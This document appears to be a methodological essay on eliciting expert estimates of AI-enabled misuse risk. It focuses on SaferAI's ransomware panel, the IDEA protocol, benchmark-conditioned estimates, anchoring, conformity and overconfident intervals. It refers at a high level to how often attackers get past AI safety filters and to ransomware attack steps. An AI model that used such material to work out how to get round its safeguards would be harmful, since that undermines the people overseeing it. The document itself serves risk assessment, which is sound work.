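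Older fields have firmer rules for choosing experts. In its 1996 position on expert elicitation for radioactive waste, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked for experts willing to publicly disclose all potential conflicts of interest. American guidance from 1997 on earthquake hazards at nuclear sites separates proponents, who argue for a particular theory, from evaluators, who question the proponents and then judge the range of defensible views. An evaluator may favour one theory but must weigh the others impartially.

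The European Food Safety Authority makes members of its scientific panels declare their interests, publishes the declarations, and excludes people whose interests conflict with a panel's work. It can still invite those people as "hearing experts", who answer questions but do not draft the opinion or vote on it. The International Agency for Research on Cancer gives a similar role to "invited specialists", who join the discussion but take no part in the final evaluation of whether something causes cancer.

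A developer's staff can see which requests the filters blocked, how banned users come back, and the results of red-team tests that the company never publishes. A panel that fully excluded them and had no access to this information would be impartial but badly informed. Participants in the workshop described by Jackson and colleagues thought that no organisation should both provide services to a developer and later audit it. If researchers applied the same rule to panels on safeguards, they might struggle to find enough experts.

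The hearing-expert arrangement looks like the best fit for AI safeguards. Developers' staff and vendors would present their data and answer questions, and people without a stake would give the estimates. Because developers would choose what to present, the panel would also need someone independent with direct access to the records. If researchers do let experts with a stake give estimates, they can at least calculate the result with and without those estimates. Readers could then see how much the result depends on them, though a large difference wouldn't prove bias, because the insiders may know better.

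### Whether reputation predicts accuracy

Researchers tend to choose experts by reputation, publications and years of experience. In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) tested whether these criteria predict performance. They asked experts to predict their own and their colleagues' performance on sets of questions, then compared the predictions with the results. The experts largely agreed on who would do best, but their rankings poorly predicted who did well. Experience and publications were not reliable predictors either.

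In the survey by Parry and colleagues, virologists predicted the results of the laboratory trial less accurately than biosecurity experts or superforecasters did. Knowing a subject and estimating quantities in it seem to be partly separate skills. That would be a problem for anyone who recruits experts on track record, as SaferAI did, or relies on experts' own accounts of what they know.

Credentials still have some use, because a person who can't follow a question about privilege escalation or virus culture is unlikely to answer it well. Once candidates can follow the questions, Burgman and colleagues recommend broadly defined groups, structured questions and feedback. A panel that already has five well-known cybersecurity experts would probably gain more from adding a safeguard engineer or an economist than from adding a sixth cybersecurity expert.

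Researchers can also give candidates a short test on questions with known answers, such as how often victims paid ransoms in a past year, and use the scores to select candidates or weight their estimates. But someone who accurately estimates past ransom payments may not be as accurate about attacks that use an AI model nobody has built.

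## How the questions are asked and answered

An expert can't estimate how much an AI model would help a ransomware group without knowing what the model can do, who the attackers are and how well the victims defend themselves. SaferAI gives its experts this information in writing. They estimate alone, discuss their answers and then estimate again. These steps come from the IDEA protocol, which researchers had already used in fields such as conservation. According to *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, a case study from natural resource management, one advantage of the protocol is that it fits the limited time and money available for most conservation decisions.

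### Two rounds and a discussion

In the ransomware study, each expert received the full risk model, including the attack scenario and the baseline values without AI. SaferAI's method also includes simple calibration exercises and advice on forecasting, because specialists may have little practice in estimating probabilities.

The experts worked through the questions alone, in their own time, and wrote down their reasons. Murray and colleagues then calculated the medians and looked for the parameters with the most disagreement. Superforecasters led an online meeting where the panel discussed these parameters.

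Such a meeting lets people share facts that others don't know. For example, when the panel discussed how many new groups AI would bring into ransomware, someone pointed out that the hardest barrier to becoming an affiliate is not technical. LockBit had asked applicants for a deposit of one bitcoin, and AI would not remove that requirement.

After the meeting, each expert received a summary and gave a second estimate in private. Experts did not have to agree with the group or change their answers. SaferAI then combined the second-round answers, and its protocol gives experts a chance to comment on the result.

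### Four questions for each estimate

SaferAI asks for every estimate in four parts, always in the same order:

1. the lowest plausible value
2. the highest plausible value
3. the best guess
4. the expert's confidence, from 50% to 100%, that the range contains the true value

Asking for the extremes before the best guess is meant to reduce overconfidence. People who start with a best guess tend to stay close to it and give too narrow a range. Starting with the extremes makes them consider why the value might be very low or very high before they have a best guess to defend.

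The word "plausible" is deliberately vague. Experts choose their own range and then judge how much they trust it. According to the IDEA guidance that Murray and colleagues follow, this reduces bias in experts' stated confidence.

The drawback is that one expert may give a 60% range and another a 95% range. Users of IDEA often convert all ranges to a common level by stretching or shrinking them around the best guess. Suppose an expert gives a best guess of 20% and a range from 10% to 40%, with 60% confidence. To get a 90% interval, the analyst multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end by 90/60, or 1.5, which gives 5% to 50%. This method is crude. If the expert had instead given a lowest value of 5% and 50% confidence, the lower end would be −7%, and the analyst would have to cut it off at zero.

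Murray and colleagues instead describe fitting a curve directly to the percentiles that each expert reports. If the 40% chance of being wrong is split evenly above and below the expert's range of 10% to 40%, its endpoints are the 20th and 80th percentiles. The fitted curve then gives a 90% interval without stretching the range.

### Fitting a distribution

For probabilities, SaferAI uses the beta distribution, which always stays between 0 and 1 and can lean to either side. For quantities such as attempts or dollars, it uses the PERT distribution, a beta distribution stretched to run from a minimum *a* to a maximum *b*. The best guess *m* serves as the most likely value, and the mean must satisfy:

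mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6

A computer searches for the values of *a* and *b* that bring the curve closest to the expert's percentiles, without letting it go below zero.

Fitting a PERT distribution can change an estimate. For the baseline number of ransomware groups, the most likely value is 10 and the 90% interval is 1 to 40. The closest PERT distribution ranges from about 0 to about 69. Its 95th percentile is 40, as intended, but its 5th percentile is about 3 instead of 1, because the distribution cannot extend below zero.

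The mean is (0 + 40 + 69) / 6, or about 18. Expected damage depends on the mean, so the long upper tail raises the estimated risk by about 80% compared with entering the best guess of 10. Multiplying the experts' best guesses to check a risk model will therefore give a much lower figure than the simulation does.

### Benchmark tasks as conditions

SaferAI describes the AI model to its experts by naming the hardest benchmark task the model can solve. The tasks come from two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. Cybench consists of puzzles from hacking competitions, with difficulty measured by how long the fastest human team took. BountyBench contains real software vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people for finding them. It has no comparable measure, so SaferAI had a language model rank its tasks in several ways, combined the rankings, and asked a cybersecurity expert to check part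 of the result.

Experts then answer questions of the form "Suppose this is the hardest task the model can solve. What is the chance that the attackers succeed at this step?" Solving a task means succeeding at it more than nine times out of ten. The experts also assume that the model can solve every easier task and usually fails at harder ones. They repeat the estimate for five tasks of increasing difficulty, which links benchmark results to each parameter. When a developer releases a new model, analysts can use its benchmark results to find the matching estimates without consulting the experts again.

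Real models do not solve tasks in order of difficulty. The best BountyBench result that Murray and colleagues knew of in 2025 came from an OpenAI coding agent that found five of the vulnerabilities. In SaferAI's ranking of 47 tasks from easiest to hardest, these were numbers 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41, which add up to 113. SaferAI treated the agent as a model that can solve the 14 easiest tasks, because the numbers from 1 to 14 add up to 105 and including 15 would exceed 113. The agent had failed 12 of those 14 tasks and solved three much harder ones, and the experts had never estimated the effect of a model with results like that.

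### The first study

SaferAI first tried this approach in a two-hour online workshop, described in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, March 2025). In the scenario, a crime group attacked a large American company with targeted phishing emails. Experts estimated only the chance that the group would successfully develop and deploy malware once the phishing had worked. Professional forecasters in another study had put this chance at 25% without AI.

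The experts worked in two groups and considered five Cybench tasks. For each task they had seven and a half minutes to read and estimate, five to discuss, and two and a half to revise. They gave a single probability each time, with no range. The averages of their published final answers are:

| Hardest task the AI can solve | Fastest human team | Group A | Group B | All experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
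| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | 28% | 27% | 28% |
| Network Tools | 42 minutes | 42% | 28% | 36% |
| Unbreakable | 123 minutes | 39% | 30% | 35% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 244 minutes | 58% | 33% | 48% |
| Frog WAF | 330 minutes | 72% | 38% | 58% |

Murray and colleagues concluded that the models of the time raised the chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%, and that a model able to solve all of Cybench would raise it to between 40% and 65%. The upper figures rely on very few people because, after exclusions and early departures, the published answers for the three hardest tasks come from three experts in group A and two in group B.

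The two groups saw the same tasks but disagreed about how much an AI that could solve them would help criminals, which more precise benchmark scores would not have settled. Group A argued that many crime groups have limited technical skills, so an AI that can solve such hard problems would help them a lot. Group B thought that competition puzzles are too tidy to resemble malware development, where many problems are connected, and that few criminals know how to use a language model well.

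Harder tasks did not always lead to higher estimates. The task Unbreakable took the fastest human team almost three times as long as Network Tools, but the average estimate hardly changed. One expert thought Unbreakable was more tedious than creative, and that an AI able to solve Network Tools might be more useful to an attacker.

Participants also asked how good the company's defences were, how long the attackers had, and whether the AI could solve a task every time or only once. For the later ransomware study, SaferAI described the attackers and victims in detail, set the nine-in-ten rule and gave experts far more time. Some workshop participants had also felt inclined to raise their estimate with each new task because the tasks came in order of difficulty. The ransomware panel saw all the task descriptions together, and Murray and colleagues suspect that this may also have encouraged steadily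 rising answers.

The workshop's organisers split the malware step into the chance that attackers get access to the AI's capabilities and the chance that they succeed once they have access, and asked experts only about the second. The chance of access is essentially the bypass probability, and experts could estimate it in the same format with a different kind of condition. For example, they could suppose that a professional red team needed 40 hours to get past the filter, then estimate what share of ransomware groups would get past it within a year.

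### Do the tasks fit the attack?

Members of the ransomware panel objected that some benchmark tasks were of little use for estimating the step they were asked about. The clearest case was the chance that a victim pays, because many of them found it hard to infer from hacking puzzles whether an AI would be good at negotiating a ransom. One argument was that coding and persuasion abilities used to improve together, but newer training methods can make a model much better at technical work without improving its writing. The panel also raised the possibility that, for breaking into a network, the second-hardest of the five BountyBench tasks might matter more than the hardest, because it was closer to the web vulnerabilities these attackers exploit.

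Murray and colleagues accept that the lack of suitable benchmarks is a limitation, especially for social engineering (tricking people into giving access or information). For now, they ask experts what a model that solves a task can probably do in general, instead of whether the task resembles the attack. This is reasonable for closely related skills, but for ransom negotiation the expert has to guess about the AI as well as the victim.

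Using several benchmarks for each parameter would describe the model more fully but require many more questions. Two benchmarks with five levels each have 25 combinations, so an expert would have to give 250 estimates instead of 50. Murray and colleagues suggest asking only about the most important combinations, or using a statistical model to combine several results into one measure of ability. They also want to add evidence from red-teaming, uplift studies and incident reports as it becomes available. Righetti's hypothetical laboratory trial avoids part of the problem because it would measure how much people achieve with the AI's help.

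### The workload

The ransomware panel's ten factors were the number of groups, their attempts per year, five technical steps, the chance that the victim pays, the size of the ransom and the cost of recovery. Panelists had to give four numbers and written reasons for each of the 50 estimates, and they revisited all of them in the second round.

Experts in the workshop had ten minutes of individual time per task across both rounds, and Murray and colleagues thought the workshop was too rushed. Even at that pace, 50 estimates would take more than eight hours. They say a full risk model can take an expert up to a month of part-time work.

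To limit the number of questions, the researchers did not ask about steps that already succeed at least 85% of the time without AI. For example, they put the chance of collecting a victim's files at 90%, so the panel did not estimate it. Skipping one such step matters little, since raising its chance of success from 85% to 100% increases the overall chance by only 18%. But if a model had three steps at 85%, AI that made all of them certain would increase the overall chance by 63%, and the risk model would not include that increase.

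Partly because of this workload, SaferAI replaced the human panel with a language model for its other eight risk models. It told the language model to answer as five specialists, such as a malware analyst or a threat intelligence analyst. These simulated experts gave one round of estimates, and a human expert checked the results for implausible values.

### Other protocols

IDEA is one of several established ways to question experts. Another is the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), in which the panel has to agree on a single distribution. *Update of the Scientific Opinion on the risks to plant health*, a European assessment of the plant bacterium *Xylella fastidiosa*, describes a version of SHELF. Experts first worked alone to estimate a range they thought had a 98% chance of containing the value, then discussed their estimates until they agreed on one range. They did the same for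 the median and the middle 50% of the distribution, and finally approved a curve fitted to the agreed values.

*Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* describes this way of reaching a joint answer as combining judgements behaviourally. The alternative is to calculate the group's answer from the individual ones, as IDEA does after the discussion. Cooke's protocol, named after the mathematician Roger Cooke, also does this. Experts usually give their 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, both for the real questions and for test questions whose answers the organisers know. The answers of experts who do better on the test questions get more weight.

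SHELF would be hard to use for a model as large as SaferAI's. If a panel needed half an hour to agree on each of 50 distributions, it would have to meet for 25 hours. Cooke's protocol doesn't need these meetings, but it does need test questions that resemble the real ones and have known answers, and very few such questions exist for AI misuse. IDEA is easier to arrange because experts do most of the work alone and meet only to discuss the estimates they disagree on.

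## How experts influence one another

Whether discussion between IDEA's two rounds improves estimates depends on why experts change their minds. *A normative theory of luck* distinguishes following a crowd because you believe the others know more from following it because you feel uncomfortable standing apart. When someone on SaferAI's ransomware panel mentioned LockBit's one-bitcoin deposit, colleagues had a good reason to lower their estimates of how many new groups AI would bring in. Anyone who lowered an estimate only to avoid being the outlier would have made the panel look more certain without adding knowledge.

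A number can also influence experts when no one argues for it. Anchoring is the tendency to keep an estimate too close to a number one has already seen or thought of. On a panel about AI misuse, such numbers include the baseline, the modellers' own estimates, members' earlier answers and the group's first-round figures. A confident speaker may add another during the discussion.

### Numbers from the organisers

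The baseline that SaferAI gives its experts contains most of the available evidence, so they should take it seriously, but any error in it carries over into their estimates. An expert who thinks AI would double the number of attempts will answer 400 a year if the baseline is 200, but would have answered 800 if the modellers had chosen 400, the highest of their three calculations.

Murray and colleagues warn that reviewers who receive a finished baseline model may give estimates closer to its values than they would if they had built the model themselves. They suggest that several experts could each build a model and then work towards a consensus, though this would require more resources.

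An experiment by Murray and colleagues with falsified baseline values suggests how strongly seeing another estimate might influence an expert. They had estimated a 50% chance that attackers run their code on a victim's machines, but they showed the reviewer 85%. The reviewer called this "probably a little high" and suggested 60%. For gaining administrator rights, they raised 70% to 90%, and the reviewer again found the figures a little high. For collecting the victim's files, they cut 90% to 25%, and the reviewer replied that this step wouldn't hold attackers up much.

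The reviewer objected in the right direction every time, but described a figure that the modellers had raised by 35 percentage points as only "a little high". If the reviewer would otherwise have agreed with 50%, the false number raised the answer by 10 points, to 60%. But the reviewer might have said 60% anyway. Murray and colleagues had also warned the reviewer that some values might be false, which reviewers of a real baseline are not told. Sending different starting values to different reviewers would measure the effect properly.

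Halstead and Righetti tried to prevent anchoring in their survey on computer worms by giving respondents a 16-page version of the report without the authors' probabilities or the reasoning behind them. They now think it would be better to share everything, because respondents had less information to work with, and where they disagreed with the authors, it was hard to tell why.

Researchers could question respondents twice, first without showing them the report's numbers and again after they have read the full report. The first answers would not be anchored to those numbers, and the changes between rounds would show how persuasive the report was. This takes more of the respondents' time, but it seems clearly better than asking only once, either before or after they read the report.

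### Staying close to one's own answers

Experts also anchor on their own earlier answers, as the ransomware panel may have done when it saw all five benchmark tasks together. It is partly logical for estimates to rise with task difficulty, because an AI that solves a harder task is assumed to solve the easier ones too, so its uplift should not be lower. But an expert who feels that each answer should be visibly higher than the last may give higher estimates than they believe.

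SaferAI's simulated experts sometimes estimated lower uplift for a harder task than for an easier one. Murray and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including that the language model's estimates reflected the tasks' difficulty more accurately than their own ranking. The human expert who gave one figure for all five tasks may have resisted the pressure to raise the estimate for each harder task, or may not have engaged with the tasks. Showing the tasks one at a time in random order would reduce this pressure but make the answers less consistent.

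### Agreement without accuracy

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) ran the best-known experiment on seeing other people's estimates, reported in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*. They put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked six questions about geography and crime, such as the population density of Switzerland. The students answered each question five times. Between rounds they saw the group's average on two of the questions, everyone's answers on another two, and nothing on the remaining two. They earned money only for answers close to the truth.

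When students saw other people's answers, their own answers moved much closer together and they became more confident, but the group's error did not fall significantly. Among students who did not see others' answers, the spread hardly changed.

A simple identity explains how estimates can converge without improving the group's answer:

(group mean − truth)² = average squared error of individuals − variance of their estimates

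Suppose the true value is 10 and three experts answer 2, 6 and 16. Their mean is 8. Their average squared error is 38.7 and the variance of their answers is 34.7. The difference, 4, is the squared error of the mean. If each expert moves halfway towards the mean, the answers become 5, 7 and 12. All three experts are now closer to the truth and their average squared error falls to 12.7, but the mean is still 8.

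Individuals can improve simply by moving their estimates towards the middle of the group's. *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour* describes an online guessing game in which the median individual error fell from 11.9 to 10.0 after players saw each other's answers, and then to 9.8 in a third round. The improvement may have come mostly from players moving towards the average. The small gain in the last round also suggests that a third round adds little.

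The way organisers present the group's answers also matters. According to *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence*, people follow others substantially more when they see an average than when they see the individual estimates behind it. A few extreme guesses can also distort a mean. In the Zurich experiment, they raised the mean of the first guesses at Switzerland's population density to 2,644 people per square kilometre, while the median was 130 and the truth was 184. SaferAI avoids this distortion by using medians between rounds.

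People may also respond more to high numbers than to low ones. *Crowd control* describes an experiment on estimating large quantities in which participants gave others' answers more weight when these were higher than their own. This improved accuracy because people tend to underestimate large quantities. If experts on AI misuse behave the same way, discussion would tend to push estimates of attacks and damage upwards whether or not they were too low.

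The students in the Zurich experiment could not exchange reasons, so nobody could point out a fact that the others had missed. The experiment therefore does not show that panels should never see each other's answers. However, Lorenz and colleagues also deliberately left out authority and group pressure, which could make conformity worse on a real panel. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and found that the effect of influence depends on how the first estimates are distributed and how much a few people dominate. If most of a panel's first answers err in the same direction, converging will not correct the error.

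### What discussion adds

*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* reports the most relevant test of a second round, because the questions had answers the organisers could later check. Participants predicted events on Australia's Great Barrier Reef, such as the number of starfish at one reef. They worked in eight random groups, read their group's anonymised estimates, and exchanged comments by email for ten days. Of the 76 people who completed the first round, 58 stayed for the second.

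Surprisingly, the median participant revised only three of 13 best guesses, and the researchers found more evidence of people anchoring on their own first answers than of groupthink. When participants did revise a best guess, it moved closer to the truth in a median of 67% of cases. The groups' averages moved closer in a median of 52% of cases, hardly better than chance. Six of the eight groups still became slightly more accurate overall, because their improvements tended to be larger than their setbacks.

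One would expect the gap between 67% and 52% if much of the individual improvement came from experts moving towards the middle. A risk model uses the group's estimate, so 52% is the relevant figure for AI safeguards. No control group revised its answers without feedback, so a second look alone might have produced some of the improvement.

Some of the largest gains came from correcting misunderstandings. One participant had entered 60 for starfish density, apparently confusing it with percentage coral cover, and changed this to 0.6. The true value was 0.14. Another had the reef's location wrong. The facilitator also clarified two ambiguous questions before the second round.

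Discussion between experts could be very valuable on an AI panel, because a short conversation would reveal that two experts had given the bypass probability for different units or periods. Neither would have to defer to the other's opinion of the filter.

Other IDEA groups judged whether published research findings would replicate. In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, 80% of individuals moved towards the correct answer after discussion, though moves towards it were only slightly larger than moves away from it. The paper also cites evidence that discussion works best when the more accurate people start out more confident, since confident people have more influence.

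Nobody knows whether that condition holds for AI misuse. A professional hacker may have good reason to be confident about breaking into a network, but be just as confident, with less reason, about how many criminals will start using AI. The Zurich students' rising confidence is another reason to collect confidence ratings before anyone sees the group's answers.

### The ransomware and worm panels

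Measuring how much discussion changed a panel's estimates requires the answers from both rounds. In their analysis of the ransomware panel, Murray and colleagues compare experts with one another and with simulated experts, but they do not report how much anyone's estimates changed between rounds.

The worm survey doesn't show how experts influence one another, because respondents never discussed their answers with each other or with Halstead and Righetti, who ran it. They mention a Delphi process as an option for a future version. They ran a second wave partly so that respondents could take account of a new Anthropic report on the misuse of its models, but the second wave's questions covered a longer period, so differences between the two waves can't be attributed to the report alone. In the biorisk survey by Parry, Williams and colleagues, the range of forecasts narrowed after participants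 saw both trial results and each other's answers, so either could have caused the narrowing.

SaferAI tried a second round with its simulated experts and found no significant change in the quality of the estimates. This is not very surprising, since all five ran on the same language model and so had little information to share that the others lacked.

When experts on a human panel converge, SaferAI's result can change even if the average estimate of every factor stays the same, because each run of the simulation takes all its values from one expert. For example, one expert might expect 10 groups to make 100 attempts each, and another might expect 30 groups to make 300 each. Their totals are 1,000 and 9,000 attempts, which average 5,000. If both experts settle on 20 groups and 200 attempts each, the estimated total falls by a fifth to 4,000, even though neither has learned anything new about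 criminals.

### Telling learning from conformity

Organisers can start by calculating how far each expert moved towards the group. An expert who first answers 20%, sees a median of 40% and changes the answer to 30% has moved halfway. To judge whether such moves were wise, organisers also need to ask the panel some questions whose answers they can check, such as how often victims paid ransoms last year or how long a coming red-team test will take to defeat a filter. The panel has probably learned something if its median gets closer to the truth, but probably not if the answers only bunch together.

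Experts could also give a reason each time they change an estimate, such as a new fact, a misread question or the other experts' estimates. SaferAI already asks for reasons with each estimate, so this would add little work. The reasons won't be fully reliable, because experts may not notice that the group is influencing them, or may not want to admit it.

Asking experts for their reasons would also help to interpret answers that stay the same after feedback. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* proposes using people's resistance to influence to improve group estimates. But an expert may keep an answer because they know the subject well or because they never read the feedback. Giving extra weight to experts who don't change their answers therefore seems risky on a panel on AI safeguards, unless they can explain why they didn't.

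Random assignment would give the strongest evidence of how much experts influence one another. Nine experts are too few to split into separate groups, but organisers can randomise by question, as Lorenz and colleagues did. An expert would see the group's numbers and reasons for half of the factors, and only the reasons for the other half. Organisers could also show each expert the answers of four randomly chosen colleagues. They could then measure the influence, without deceiving anyone, by checking whether experts who saw higher numbers gave higher estimates.

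Some precautions are worth taking even without such an experiment. *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues at the Intersection of National Security*, which used IDEA to score issues around AI and human enhancement, kept scores anonymous in both rounds and did not seek consensus. SaferAI's second round was similar, but the online meeting before it was probably less anonymous, because people can usually tell who is speaking. A written exchange under code names, as in the reef study, hides seniority better, but it is slower and makes it harder to question someone's reasoning on the spot. A facilitator who prefers a meeting can at least present the arguments for the highest and lowest estimates before showing the median, and ask the best-known expert to speak last.

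## How wide the estimates are, and whether stated ranges are wide enough

Discussion can bring experts' best guesses closer together, but a risk model also needs a measure of how wrong each guess could be. The width of each expert's 90% interval provides this. It is separate from the spread, which is the difference between experts' best guesses. If three experts estimate that a ransomware group makes 150, 400 and 1,100 attempts a year, the spread is large whether each expert's interval is a hundred attempts wide or several thousand.

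Experts are overprecise if their intervals contain the true value less often than they say. Checking this usually requires the true values, which are rarely known for AI misuse. But if the experts' estimates differ widely and their intervals are narrow, most of the panel must be overprecise, whatever the true value is.

### Detecting overprecision without the answers

Suppose three experts give 90% intervals of 100 to 200, 300 to 500 and 800 to 1,500. The intervals don't overlap, so at least two of them must miss the true value. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) says that such cases are not uncommon, and gives the example of one expert whose interval runs from 0 to 1 and another whose interval runs from 10 to 11.

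A single question is weak evidence that experts' intervals are too narrow, because a well-calibrated expert's 90% interval still misses the true value one time in ten, and experts who rely on the same evidence may miss together. Luck can't explain misses that persist over many questions. Suppose that on every question, no value lies in more than four of a panel's nine intervals. The panel's average hit rate is then at most 44%, whatever the true values are. At most four of the nine experts can be reaching 90%, so at least five are overprecise.

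Experts' intervals may overlap and still all miss the true value. *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) examined 40 panels that had answered questions with known answers, and found that agreement among the experts did not predict how well the panel performed. Intervals can also fail to overlap simply because the experts understood the question differently.

### The ransomware panel

Murray and colleagues used another check on SaferAI's nine ransomware experts. They reasoned that experts should be less sure of an answer when equally informed colleagues disagree with it, so experts far from the group should give wider ranges. For each expert, they calculated the rank correlation between the widths of the expert's ranges and the distances of the best guesses from the group's mean. A correlation of 1 would mean that the expert's ranges always widened as the best guesses got further from the mean,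 and 0 would mean no such tendency.

The nine correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38, so at least one expert's ranges were almost unrelated to how unusual the answers were. Murray and colleagues caution that the correlations measure whether experts respond sensibly to disagreement, not whether they are right, since all nine might be far from the truth.

The correlation also can't show whether the ranges are wide enough, because it would stay the same if an expert made every range ten times narrower. Even the expert who scored 0.8 could be badly overprecise. The correlation doesn't account for the confidence that experts attach to their ranges, and someone who disagrees with the group because they know more gets a low score. A better test of overprecision would be to convert all the intervals to 90% confidence and count how many overlap. The panel's 50 estimates would provide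 less evidence than 50 independent ones, though, because they cover only ten factors and an expert who misjudges a factor will probably do so at all five levels of AI ability.

The panel's estimates of counts and damages varied far more than its probabilities, and they diverged further as the benchmark tasks got harder. The variance of the probabilities stayed about the same. Murray and colleagues think some of the growing spread reflects real uncertainty about what an AI that solves very hard tasks could do for criminals, but the 100% limit on probabilities could also explain the difference. The chance of success at each of the five technical steps starts at 50% or more, so AI can at most double it, while the number of attackers could rise tenfold.

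Small differences between probabilities can matter a great deal for safeguards. If one expert puts a filter's bypass probability at 0.1% and another at 5%, they nearly agree on how much of the harm added by AI the filter prevents, but differ fiftyfold on how much gets past it.

### What the experts disagreed about

Murray and colleagues' summary of the panel's discussion suggests that many of the differences came from how the experts pictured the attack. One of the widest spreads concerned lateral movement, the step in which attackers get from the first machine to others on the network. They can do this by exploiting software flaws or by tricking employees. An AI would need strong technical skills to help with the first but not the second, so the experts found it hard to give one number for both. They also disagreed about using AI to automate hours of trial and error, which could help attackers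 a lot but might also set off alarms.

When estimating the step of running malicious code, experts had to decide which criminals to consider. Some argued that AI would raise the average by helping weaker groups, even if it did nothing for strong ones. But weaker groups may also carry out fewer attacks, so helping them may change the total less. Someone pointed out that eight brokers account for 80% of the advertised access to hacked networks, which suggests that a few skilled people do much of the work.

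The experts described the technical work as the most time-consuming part of an attack and thought AI could reduce it drastically. They could not settle whether groups would use the time saved to attempt more attacks, since more attacks attract more police attention. Some argued that ransom payments depend on company policy and on what the victim can afford. Others thought AI might make nastier attacks possible, such as threatening to harm hospital patients, which could bring in much larger sums.

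Disagreements like these may explain why experts give narrow intervals that are far apart. An expert who has decided that groups won't risk more attacks will give a range around the present 200 a year, and one who expects them to use all the time they save might give a range around 600. Each range covers the uncertainty within one account but leaves out the chance that the other account is right. An expert who gives the first account a 70% chance and the second 30% should have an interval that includes both numbers, and a mean of 320. Organisers could ask for these probabilities after the discussion, once everyone has heard the competing accounts.

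### How often 90% intervals contain the truth

People's 90% intervals typically contain the true value only about 50% of the time, according to *Overconfidence in interval estimates* by McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv. They asked information technology professionals and students in San Diego about both the IT industry and the students' university. The two groups were about equally overconfident. Experts' intervals were centred closer to the truth but were presumably also narrower, which would have cancelled the advantage.

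The largest body of evidence on experts comes from studies that use Cooke's protocol, in which experts also answer test questions from their own field. Cooke and colleagues analysed 49 such studies, with 530 experts and 580 test questions. They tested whether the true values fell below each expert's 5th percentile, between the 5th and 95th, and above the 95th about as often as they should. About three quarters of the experts failed at the 5% level, a test that only one in twenty experts with accurate percentiles would fail. Not all of these failures are due to ranges that are too narrow, because an expert whose estimates are consistently too high would also fail.

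An earlier version of the collection contains roughly 5,000 intervals at the 90% level. *A study of expert overconfidence* (Lin and Bier, 2008) found that the degree of overconfidence differed significantly between studies, experts and questions. Some experts do well. The best expert on the panel failed the test in only seven of 33 newer studies examined in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017). Chance alone does not explain the differences between experts, which were usually smaller when Cooke and colleagues randomly shuffled the answers among the members of each panel.

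Expert estimates can be wrong by a very large factor. Cooke calculated the percentage error of about 10,000 expert estimates and found that the average never stabilized, because ever larger errors kept appearing.

Weather forecasters, racetrack bettors and experienced bridge players are among the few groups known for good calibration, and all of them quickly find out whether they were right, which experts on AI misuse rarely do. Without test questions, nobody can measure how much too narrow the ransomware panel's intervals were, but they were probably not much better than those of experts in other fields.

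### What narrow ranges do to expected harm

A range that is too narrow can make expected harm far too low, even if the best guess is right. To see why, suppose that the damage from an attack follows a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the damage follows a bell curve. Many attacks then do moderate damage and a few do an enormous amount. If the 90% interval runs from the median divided by k to the median multiplied by k, then:

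mean / median = exp(σ² / 2), where σ = ln(k) / 1.645

| k | Mean relative to the median | Share of the mean from damage above the interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.2 times | 16% |
| 10 | 2.7 times | 40% |
| 30 | 8.5 times | 66% |
| 100 | 50 times | 88% |

Suppose an expert correctly puts the median damage from an attack at $10 million and gives a 90% interval from $1 million to $100 million. The mean is then about $27 million. If the interval should have run from $100,000 to $1 billion, the mean is about $500 million, so the expert's range understates the expected harm about 19-fold. It understates the annual value of a safeguard that prevents one such attack a year by the same factor. The relative risk reduction would not change, because the same error affects the risk with and without the safeguard.

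These figures depend on how far the distribution extends. If no attack could cause more than $10 billion in damage, the mean with the wider interval would be about $250 million, still more than nine times the expert's figure. SaferAI's PERT distributions also have an upper limit.

In two of SaferAI's nine models, espionage by states and ransomware against large firms, expected damage was lower with the best AI of the time than without AI. The estimates for these models came from simulated experts, and Murray and colleagues give two explanations. One is that the simulated experts' answers allowed for the possibility that current AI tools might mislead attackers or slow them down. The other is that their ranges tended to be narrower and more symmetrical than those in the baseline, which lowered the mean. At least some of the apparent fall in risk was therefore due to the width of the ranges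 rather than to any effect of AI on attackers.

The human panel's distribution of total risk had a heavier upper tail for more capable AI. This greater uncertainty seems appropriate, since nobody had yet seen such AI in use. The simulated experts showed no such pattern.

The danger in estimating a bypass probability is that the expert will leave out a possibility. An expert might estimate that 1% of attackers will get past a filter, with an interval from 0.5% to 2%. But suppose there is a 10% chance that someone publishes a method that lets 80% of attackers through. The expected bypass probability is then 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 80% = 8.9%, almost nine times the expert's best guess.

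### Better questions

Some evidence supports SaferAI's four-part question, in which experts choose their own range and then state their confidence in it. Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, tested it in three studies with 79 specialists, who estimated rates of infectious disease or populations of marine invertebrates. Their 80% intervals contained the truth 68% of the time. Two of the studies suggested that this format works better than asking for a range at a fixed confidence level. The estimated improvement was moderate (0.61 standard deviations), but with so few participants its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.04 to 1.18.

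A hit rate of 68% is still too low for estimating expected harm. If an 80% interval runs from a tenth of the median to ten times the median, a lognormal distribution fitted to it has a mean of 5 times the median. If the interval has only a 68% chance of containing the true value, the mean should be 14 times the median, almost three times as high.

Giving the range before the best guess is less clearly helpful. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* tested this order. Kelly and Mandel cite that paper in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments* when they write that methods of this kind have not received much support. Hu and Simmons (2023) report that asking separately for the lower and upper ends of the range helps slightly.

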